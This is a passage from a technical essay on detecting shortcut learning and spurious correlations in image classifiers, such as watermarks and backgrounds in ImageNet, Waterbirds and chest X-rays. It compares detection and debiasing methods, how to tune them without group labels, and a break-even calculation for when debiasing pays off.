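At the utility levels of the real attributes, AUC fell by up to about 0.2. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, and guessing gives 0.5, so this is a large drop. It is roughly a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and their correlation with the diagnosis rarely reverses completely.

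The audit covers only recorded attributes, so it could not have found ImageNet's carton watermark without a record of which images had it. It also does not show whether an attribute is a legitimate clue. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts.

### Features that a network learns too easily

Another approach, which needs no attribute labels, is to look for signs that a network is solving a task in a suspiciously easy way. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they find the images in a sample of training data whose features are most similar to the image's, and predict its label from theirs. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this prediction stays the same. If the prediction is "dog" at the first layer and "cat"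 at every later one, the depth is 2.

One experiment tested whether depth predicts which feature a network will use. Each image stacked two small pictures, with the spurious one on top and the core one below, and both agreed perfectly with the label. The pictures included handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The top picture was then blanked out in the test images.

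| Top picture (depth) | Bottom picture (depth) | Accuracy, both pictures | Accuracy, top blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12 | 98.95 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95 | 50.75 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.91 | 98.30 |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 99.97 | 50.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74 | 99.50 |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97 | 68.78 |

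The network ignored the spurious picture when it was harder than the core one. When it was easier, accuracy usually fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. The last row is less clear because accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ordinary accuracy was at least 98.9% in every case, so it did not reveal these drops.

The same correlation can also be harmful for one model and harmless for another. Murali and colleagues give the example of images of digits, with a white patch in one corner if the digit is even and in another if it is odd. A network that takes position into account can use the patch as a shortcut, but a network that processes small pieces of the image separately, without using their positions, cannot. A test for shortcuts therefore applies to a dataset and a model together.

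One plots the depths of many images and looks for a peak in the early layers. Murali and colleagues found such peaks within two epochs of training on several medical datasets. In a network trained to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, heatmaps showed that the early layers focused on irrelevant marks and on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. Patients with drains may also have had more obvious disease, so the drains may not explain the whole difference.

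An early peak is suspicious only if the task should be hard. Diagnosing a collapsed lung is hard even for radiologists, but an early layer could legitimately recognise some ImageNet classes by their distinctive texture or colour. The method could also miss a shortcut that is only slightly easier than the core feature, because the shortcut would not produce a separate peak.

### Letting a person judge the candidates

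Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, look for candidate shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a classifier for the task. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Ideally, each number represents one property, such as brightness or size. The test has four steps:

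1. Train the autoencoder to describe each image with 10 or 32 numbers.
2. Rank the numbers by how much their distributions differ between classes, and by how much weight a simple classifier gives them.
3. Change one highly ranked number at a time and reconstruct the image to see what changes.
4. Ask a person whether the change is relevant to the task.

On each of six image and audio datasets, a shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers. Four of these shortcuts were already well known, such as the background in Waterbirds and patients' position in COVID-19 X-rays. The test also revealed a shortcut in a dataset of lemons, where close-up photographs tended to show bad fruit and distant ones good fruit. Heatmaps for CelebA highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, which did not make the gender shortcut obvious. The autoencoder can show that shortcut because it changes the whole face.

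A single number often represents several properties at once, especially if they are correlated. In the COVID-19 data, changing the number that represents the patient's position could also change the appearance of the lungs. A person may still recognise the shortcut but find it harder to tell which property the label depends on. The results are also sensitive to the autoencoder's settings, which Müller and colleagues tuned for each dataset. The test would probably work less well on ImageNet, since a few dozen numbers are unlikely to capture a faint watermark in one class out of a thousand.

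### ShortcutProbe

ShortcutProbe combines detection with debiasing and needs neither attribute labels nor a human judge. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from the idea that if a network gives the same answer to images of different classes, those images may share a spurious feature. A waterbird and a landbird might both get the label "waterbird" because both are on water. The method works as follows:

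1. It takes held-out images and splits each class into a half with higher loss and a half with lower loss, which stand for wrong and right predictions.
2. It keeps the images in each half on which the network is most confident.
3. It finds a small set of directions in the network's features that are enough to produce the network's predictions for both kinds of image.
4. It retrains the last layer to classify the images correctly while making those directions useless for predicting the label.

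The split always produces "wrong" predictions to analyse, even if the network classified every image correctly, so the method always finds some directions to suppress. In shortcut-free data, two animals might get the same label because they look alike, and the directions they share could be part of the core feature.

On data with known correlations, Zheng and colleagues report large gains in worst-group accuracy, from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which they treat race and gender as spurious. But on CheXpert, suppressing random directions also gave better worst-group accuracy than retraining without suppression, so these gains do not prove that the method identified the right features.

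Debiasing a dataset wrongly thought to contain a shortcut could lower average accuracy. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Waterbirds but fell by 3.8 on CelebA and 11.8 on CheXpert. The CheXpert loss may be acceptable because accuracy on the worst group rose by 53 points, but there would be no such gain on data without a shortcut.

### Which of two features a model prefers

If someone knows that two features are correlated, an experiment can show which one a model would use. A 2026 experiment did this for 37 features of text. The researchers trained a small language model to sort passages into two categories that differed in two features. In one case, the categories were Spanish computer code and English prose. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

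They repeated this for 663 pairs of features and gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicted which feature the model would use in 92% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features. Lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a different feature instead.

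The scores depend on the training method. The ranking for a fully retrained model correlated at only 0.63 with the ranking for a simple classifier trained on the model's fixed features, so last-layer retraining might favour different cues from full training. The scores were also less reliable in a version with six features and several classes, which is closer to ImageNet.

The researchers also added counterexamples in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. The number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. Bias magnitude depends only on shares, so it would be the same for 10 counterexamples in 1,000 images as for 1,000 in 100,000. Yet a model might learn the core feature much better from the larger set.

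*Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen et al., 2025) measures how much image classifiers rely on spurious correlations. The method alters an image until one classifier's output changes, then gives the altered image to other classifiers. If the same alteration changes the outputs of both a hair-colour classifier and a gender classifier, the two probably use some of the same features. The method detected correlations that Cohen et al. had planted, but someone still has to choose which classifiers to compare and decide whether a shared feature is legitimate.

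### False alarms on clean data

A test can identify a dataset as shortcut-free only if "no shortcut" is one of its possible results. Its findings are also hard to trust unless researchers have tried it on data without shortcuts. The table compares the tests on both points.

| Test | What it needs | Can it find nothing? | Tried on data without a known shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude and prevalence | Labels for the attribute | Yes, for that attribute | Only on data built to have zero magnitude |
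| Utility and detectability | Recorded attributes | Yes, for single attributes | No |
| Prediction depth | A trained network and an idea of the task's difficulty | Yes, if there is no early peak | Yes, on a few simple datasets |
| Autoencoder | A human judge | Only if the judge rejects every candidate | No |
| ShortcutProbe | Held-out images | No | No |

Prediction depth has the best evidence. Murali and colleagues trained one network on ordinary KMNIST characters and another on the same characters with a white patch whose position indicated the class. In this case, prediction depth distinguished the clean data from the data with a shortcut, averaging 5.25 without the patch and 1.06 with it. The network trained with the patch classified only about 8% of ordinary characters correctly, while the other classified about 98% correctly.

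One such comparison is not enough to establish how often the test would raise a false alarm. MNIST has no known shortcut, but its mean depth was only 2.2 because its digits are easy to recognise. Someone who expected the digits to be as hard to recognise as KMNIST characters might wrongly suspect a shortcut.

The autoencoder test has a different weakness, which is that all six datasets Müller and colleagues used contained a shortcut. They conclude that a judge needs to review only three candidates to find a shortcut if there is one. But even a clean dataset has three highest-ranked candidates, and a judge who expects a shortcut may mistake one of them for it. An experiment could measure how often this happens by giving judges a mixture of clean and biased datasets without telling them which are which.

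The searches of ImageNet for spurious features also depended mostly on human judgement, and none included a comparable dataset known to be clean.

### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

Better tests could reduce false alarms, but, as Alavi points out, no test can identify a shortcut from training data alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN* for data that combine several environments, such as different hospitals or periods, without a record of which environment each example came from.

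In their example, the label takes two values, and each image shows one of two digit shapes in one of two colours. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in two possible worlds.

| World and feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is core: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is core: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is core: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
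| Colour is core: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both worlds, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the combined images, only colour agrees in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Because the combined data are identical, no analysis of them can tell the worlds apart. With environment labels the difference is obvious, because only the core feature agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment.

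Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on images where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. One of the methods was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses environment labels to look for features with a stable relation to the label.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy, shape is core | Accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
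| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL made the classifier rely on shape both when colour was spurious and when colour was the core feature. It therefore did far better than ERM in the first case and far worse in the second. Only IRM did well in both. EIIL's failure in the second case is an extreme example of the harm debiasing can do when a method misidentifies the shortcut.

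The same combined data could even arise when neither feature is spurious. Suppose the label depends on both shape and colour. When they indicate the same label, that label is right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, colour is right 65% of the time. These rules produce the same percentages. If they hold everywhere, a classifier should use both features, and removing either would lower accuracy.

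Lin and colleagues' theorem extends the ambiguity to any combined data with a spurious feature. There is always another possible explanation of the same data in which part of that feature is core. The theorem shows that measuring a correlation, or a model's reliance on it, cannot determine whether the correlation will hold elsewhere, though both can still be measured.

Every method that tries to answer this question therefore needs an assumption or extra information. LfF assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, and the medical audit and the autoencoder test rely on human knowledge. ZIN, a method proposed by Lin and colleagues, uses additional records, such as when or where each example was collected, to divide the data into groups. It looks for the division in which classifiers fitted separately to each group most outperform one shared classifier. A large difference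 in performance means that some feature's relation to the label differs between groups, and ZIN then trains the shared classifier to avoid that feature.

This works only if the records are informative. If the link between watermarks and cartons were equally strong in every year, dividing the images by year would not show that it is spurious. Lin and colleagues derive conditions that the records must meet and prove that the method can fail if these conditions are not met.

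### What a negative result licenses

Finding no correlation between one attribute and the label does not rule out shortcuts based on other attributes. For example, if background and label are uncorrelated in a large, well-labelled dataset, there is little reason to correct for background, but watermarks or other cues could still be correlated with the label.

Even for a named cue, the reliability of a check depends on how many images it covers. If someone looks at 300 random images and finds no watermark, the share of watermarked images is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. But 1% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images is 12,800, about as many as ten classes contain. Such a check could easily miss a shortcut that affects one class, as the carton watermark does.

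How much a negative result from a broader test tells us depends on how often the test misses shortcuts and how common they are. Suppose a test detects 90% of datasets with a shortcut and wrongly flags 20% of those without one. If 30 of 100 datasets contain a shortcut, 59 pass the test, and 3 of those (5%) contain one. If 70 contain a shortcut, 31 pass, and 7 of those (23%) contain one. None of the studies above measured these error rates over a large collection of datasets, so a negative result cannot yet establish that ImageNet or CIFAR-10 is shortcut-free. Experiments with planted features, such as Kuang and colleagues' unbiased digits, avoid this problem for the feature they control, but their images are much less like natural photographs.

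Good average accuracy on new data does not rule out a harmful shortcut either. On standard test sets collected under different conditions from the training data, models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually do better, which suggests that harmful shortcuts are rare. But in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found subsets of such test sets, sometimes more than half of a set, on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Averaging over the whole test set hides these failures. The researchers searched specifically for such subsets, so the size of the subsets does not indicate how common harmful shortcuts are.

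## How to decide when the shortcut is unknown

No test can prove that a dataset has no shortcuts, so a practitioner may try a debiasing method and keep whichever model scores best on validation data, the held-out examples used to choose settings. This protects accuracy fairly well if there is no shortcut, but if there is one, it tends to reject the models that have stopped using it.

### Why tuning on ordinary data favours ERM

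Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut. In the invented example of 1,000 bird photographs, someone going by average accuracy would choose ERM, even though the debiased classifier was 40 points more accurate for waterbirds on land.

In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Waterbirds and found that accuracy on bias-aligned validation images fell for many epochs before recovering, while accuracy on bias-conflicting ones kept rising. Average validation accuracy dipped too, because most images are bias-aligned. Practitioners often stop training when validation accuracy has not improved for a few epochs, so they could stop during this dip.

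The search for LfF settings in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* shows how tuning can effectively disable a method. As the setting q in the helper model's loss approaches zero, that loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy and LfF approaches ERM. The paper's appendix reports a search over seven values of q, from 0.05 to 0.95, on six datasets. Validation accuracy selected 0.05 on five datasets and 0.1 on the other. The best value for Waterbirds was 0.75.

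The same tendency is useful on clean data. One of the six datasets was CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species and has no known shortcut. LfF tuned by validation accuracy scored 74.0% on CUB, compared with 74.8% for ERM. That loss of 0.8 points is much smaller than the 16 to 24 points that Kuang and colleagues measured on unbiased data with LfF's default settings.

Some methods still lost accuracy after tuning. JTT scored 69.9% on CUB, perhaps because the search covered only 10 or 25 repetitions of misclassified images. MaskTune scored 70.1%. It hides the parts of each image that an ERM network relied on most, then trains the network for one more epoch. This means that it hides the bird when the network was already relying on the bird to classify the image.

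### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure how much tuning without group labels costs on biased data:

price of unawareness = best worst-group accuracy among all settings tried / worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy

A ratio of 1 means that choosing by average accuracy lost nothing. The table shows their results on Waterbirds. The last column is the average over all settings, which is the expected result of choosing one at random.

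| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group, chosen setting | Price of unawareness | Worst group, random setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.7 | 44.9 | 1.03 | 27.2 |
| MaskTune | 98.2 | 35.7 | 1.53 | 46.8 |
| LfF | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.32 | 51.7 |
| JTT | 97.7 | 44.5 | 1.36 | 49.6 |

JTT's drop in worst-group accuracy implies that some setting reached about 60%, but tuning by average accuracy selected one that did no better than ERM. For JTT and MaskTune, tuning this way was worse than choosing a setting at random. LfF still beat ERM by about six points after tuning, so not every method lost all its benefit.

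The ratio may be somewhat too high for methods with many settings, because its numerator is the best result on the test data. The best of JTT's 25 combinations is more likely to have come out on top by chance than the best of LfF's seven values.

Published comparisons often avoid this problem by using information that a practitioner would not have. The standard Waterbirds validation set has balanced groups, so even average accuracy on it partly reflects whether a model uses the background. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore reweighted it to match the training data. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method in the comparison uses group labels to select the final model, even if it trains without them. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that when models were selected without group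 labels on CelebA, many of the methods that infer groups did worse than ERM, which scored only 47.7% on the worst group.

### Choosing settings without group labels

A simple alternative is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels. In the invented bird example, ERM gets 86% of waterbirds right and the debiased model 93%, so this rule selects the debiased model. *Change is Hard* uses six datasets to compare rules for when to stop training. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best achievable, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave one 1.8 points below.

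The rule works when the shortcut's failures are concentrated in one class. If the failures are spread evenly across classes, or the conflicting examples are a tiny part of every class, worst-class accuracy adds little information beyond average accuracy. The rule would also be hard to use on ImageNet, where each class has only 50 validation images and the worst of the 1,000 classes may have ambiguous labels.

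Other rules replace the missing group labels with guesses. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups validation images by their true label and the label that a deliberately biased classifier predicts, then averages accuracy across these groups. On biased data, an image whose two labels differ probably conflicts with the shortcut.

On clean data, an image that the biased classifier gets wrong is more likely to be difficult or mislabelled. The rule gives every combination equal weight, so these few images could determine most of the score, much as such images dominate training under De Moura Matos and colleagues' weights. The rule could therefore select a model that handles typical images badly.

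Two related methods also infer groups. Ghaznavi (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, infers environments in which the correlation differs and chooses settings by accuracy in the worst one. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two classifiers on different halves of the data and pushes each to imitate the other's confident mistakes. It chooses settings by the number of imitated mistakes and infers groups from the finished classifiers' mistakes. On clean data, both methods could again separate easy images from hard ones.

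One could also edit the validation images. *BiasEdit* (2026) describes a way to detect attributes that may be spurious and edit them to create bias-conflicting images, which can then form a less biased validation set. This works only if the detector finds the right attribute.

Even correct group labels may not be enough to tune a method reliably. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found tuning unreliable when validation data contain few examples from minority groups. If a group makes up 1% of 1,000 validation images, its accuracy is estimated from ten images. For a true accuracy of 70%, that estimate would have a standard error of about 14 points, larger than many of the differences between settings.

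### TAB, a method with nothing to tune

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid most of the tuning with a method called Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), which adds no settings to those of ordinary training:

1. Train an ordinary network and record its loss on each training image throughout training.
2. Within each class, divide the images into two clusters with similar loss histories.
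3. Add random copies of images from the smaller cluster until both clusters are the same size.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset.

TAB scored 55.9% on the worst Waterbirds group, 11 points above ERM, and lost 0.2 points of average accuracy. On CelebA it gained 5 points on the worst group and lost 0.8 on average. Group DRO, which had group labels, reached 68.5% on the worst Waterbirds group and 85.7% on the worst CelebA group. TAB may fall short partly because only about 41% of the bias-conflicting images in each dataset ended up in the smaller clusters.

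TAB's price of unawareness is 1 by definition, because there is only one setting to choose. But TAB does not avoid the tuning problem completely, since it uses ERM's learning rate and stops training the final network based on validation accuracy.

TAB splits each class into two clusters, even if no minority group exists. Suppose a clean class has 100 images, of which the network learns 80 early and 20 late, and three of the late images are mislabelled. TAB adds 60 copies of the late images to balance the clusters, so each late image appears four times on average. The mislabelled share of the class rises from 3% to 7.5%. This is milder than LfF's weighting in the earlier example, but the effect grows as the smaller cluster shrinks. If that cluster held only two images, each would appear 49 times.

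Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested TAB on data they describe as unbiased. When the network classified coloured digits as odd or even and colour was unrelated to the label, TAB's accuracy was similar to ERM's. It was also similar in a ten-class version, but there colour and label were still weakly correlated, because half the images of each digit had that digit's own colour.

The result on CUB is less favourable to TAB, which scored 73.0% against 74.8% for ERM, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for each. The researchers call TAB's accuracy competitive, but it lost more accuracy here than on Waterbirds or CelebA. They also note that accuracy on the worst class rose from 16.7% to 18.9%. That gain means little, because the averages are consistent with TAB classifying just one more of 30 test images correctly in two of three runs. CUB has only about 24 training images per class,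 and the loss might be smaller with larger classes. Still, the CUB result is direct evidence that a method without settings can reduce accuracy when there is no known shortcut.

### The choice of groups

A practitioner who has some group labels may not know whether they are the relevant ones. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. In the X-ray task, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious feature was a pacemaker. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the images for one sex and 80% for the other, so the model's validation accuracy differed between the sexes. Someone who noticed this might try to close the gap by balancing the data by sex.

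When pacemakers are the shortcut, a method can weaken their link to the diagnosis if the groups are defined by both pacemaker and diagnosis. Balancing by sex leaves that link unchanged. Across the four datasets, the best groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07 with Group DRO or resampling, while others lowered it by up to 0.08. Groups based on the second attribute, such as sex, did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments.

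Debiasing with random groups also usually did worse than ERM. Because random groups are unrelated to the shortcut, this suggests that debiasing on irrelevant groups can itself do harm. However, all the training data contained a shortcut, so these experiments do not measure the effect of debiasing clean data. Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who have no idea whether their attributes are related to a bias should not use them for debiasing.

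Moderately inaccurate labels for the right groups were less of a problem. Group DRO and resampling got noticeably worse only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, and even then they beat ERM. Choosing the right attribute therefore seems to matter more than labelling it perfectly.

### A break-even calculation

Without reliable tuning, the decision depends on how likely a shortcut is and how much debiasing would gain or lose. Let G be the accuracy that debiasing gains if a shortcut exists, C the accuracy it loses if none exists, and P the probability that one exists. Debiasing pays on average if P × G is greater than (1 − P) × C, which means:

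P > C / (C + G)

In the table, G comes from Kuang and colleagues' results on data with strong correlation throughout, and C comes from their results on unbiased data. Their technique, Debias in Destruction (DiD), hides the core feature from the helper.

| Data | Method | G | C | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | LfF | 11.2 | 23.95 | 0.68 |
| Colored MNIST | LfF with DiD | 14.6 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
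| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | LfF | 3.6 | 15.9 | 0.81 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | LfF with DiD | 6.1 | 10.6 | 0.63 |

On the digits, LfF alone is worth using only if a strong shortcut is more likely than not, but a 6% chance is enough to justify using LfF with DiD. On the photographs, the threshold for LfF with DiD is ten times as high, so the digit figures are a poor guide to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to your own data, and the same advice applies to estimating G and C.

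The calculation also assumes that every point of average accuracy on a balanced test set is equally valuable. In such a set with ten colours, about 90% of the images conflict with the shortcut. On the strongly biased digits, LfF gained 17.1 points on these bias-conflicting images and lost 42.4 on the bias-aligned ones. LfF with DiD gained 18.4 and lost 21.7. The next table shows how the break-even probability changes with the weight given to bias-conflicting images, assuming C stays the same.

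| Weight on bias-conflicting images | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never pays | never pays |
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.05 |

If the model will be used on data like the training set, where only 2% of the images conflict with the shortcut, neither method improves average accuracy. Debiasing becomes worthwhile when the correlation is likely to change or when errors on the conflicting images are especially harmful. If a point gained in the shortcut case is worth five points lost in the clean case, the threshold becomes C / (C + 5G). On the digits, that lowers the threshold from 0.68 to 0.30 for LfF and from 0.06 to 0.01 for DiD.

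A further assumption is that the data contain either a strong, widespread shortcut or none. When only one of the ten colours was strongly correlated with a digit, LfF lost 26 points on average, so it would not be worth using however likely such a shortcut was. Adding DiD to LfF reduced the loss to 0.7 points and raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images to 5.3 points above ERM's. The combination is then worth using only if the bias-conflicting images matter more than the others.

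Tuning the methods would change both G and C. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation, with G taken from worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and C from average accuracy on CUB. The threshold is 0.11 for tuned LfF and 0.14 for TAB, while tuned JTT is never worth using because it did not improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. These figures treat a point of accuracy on a group with about 1% of the training images as equal to a point of average accuracy. Someone who cares only about average accuracy on similar data would use neither LfF nor TAB, since both also had slightly lower average accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds.

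The probability of a shortcut has to come from knowledge of how people collected the data, perhaps combined with a detection test. In the earlier invented example, a dataset that passed the test still had a 5% or 23% chance of containing a shortcut, depending on how common shortcuts were beforehand. With DiD's threshold of 0.06 (6%) on the digits, debiasing is worthwhile at 23% but narrowly not at 5%.

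Nobody can calculate the threshold for ImageNet as a whole, because measuring C would require a version of the dataset without shortcuts. The calculation is easier for a known cue, where P can stand for the share of images encountered in use that contain it. Li and colleagues' watermark augmentation lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.07 points and raised accuracy on watermarked images by about 19.6 points. It would therefore raise overall accuracy if more than about 0.4% of the images had a similar watermark.
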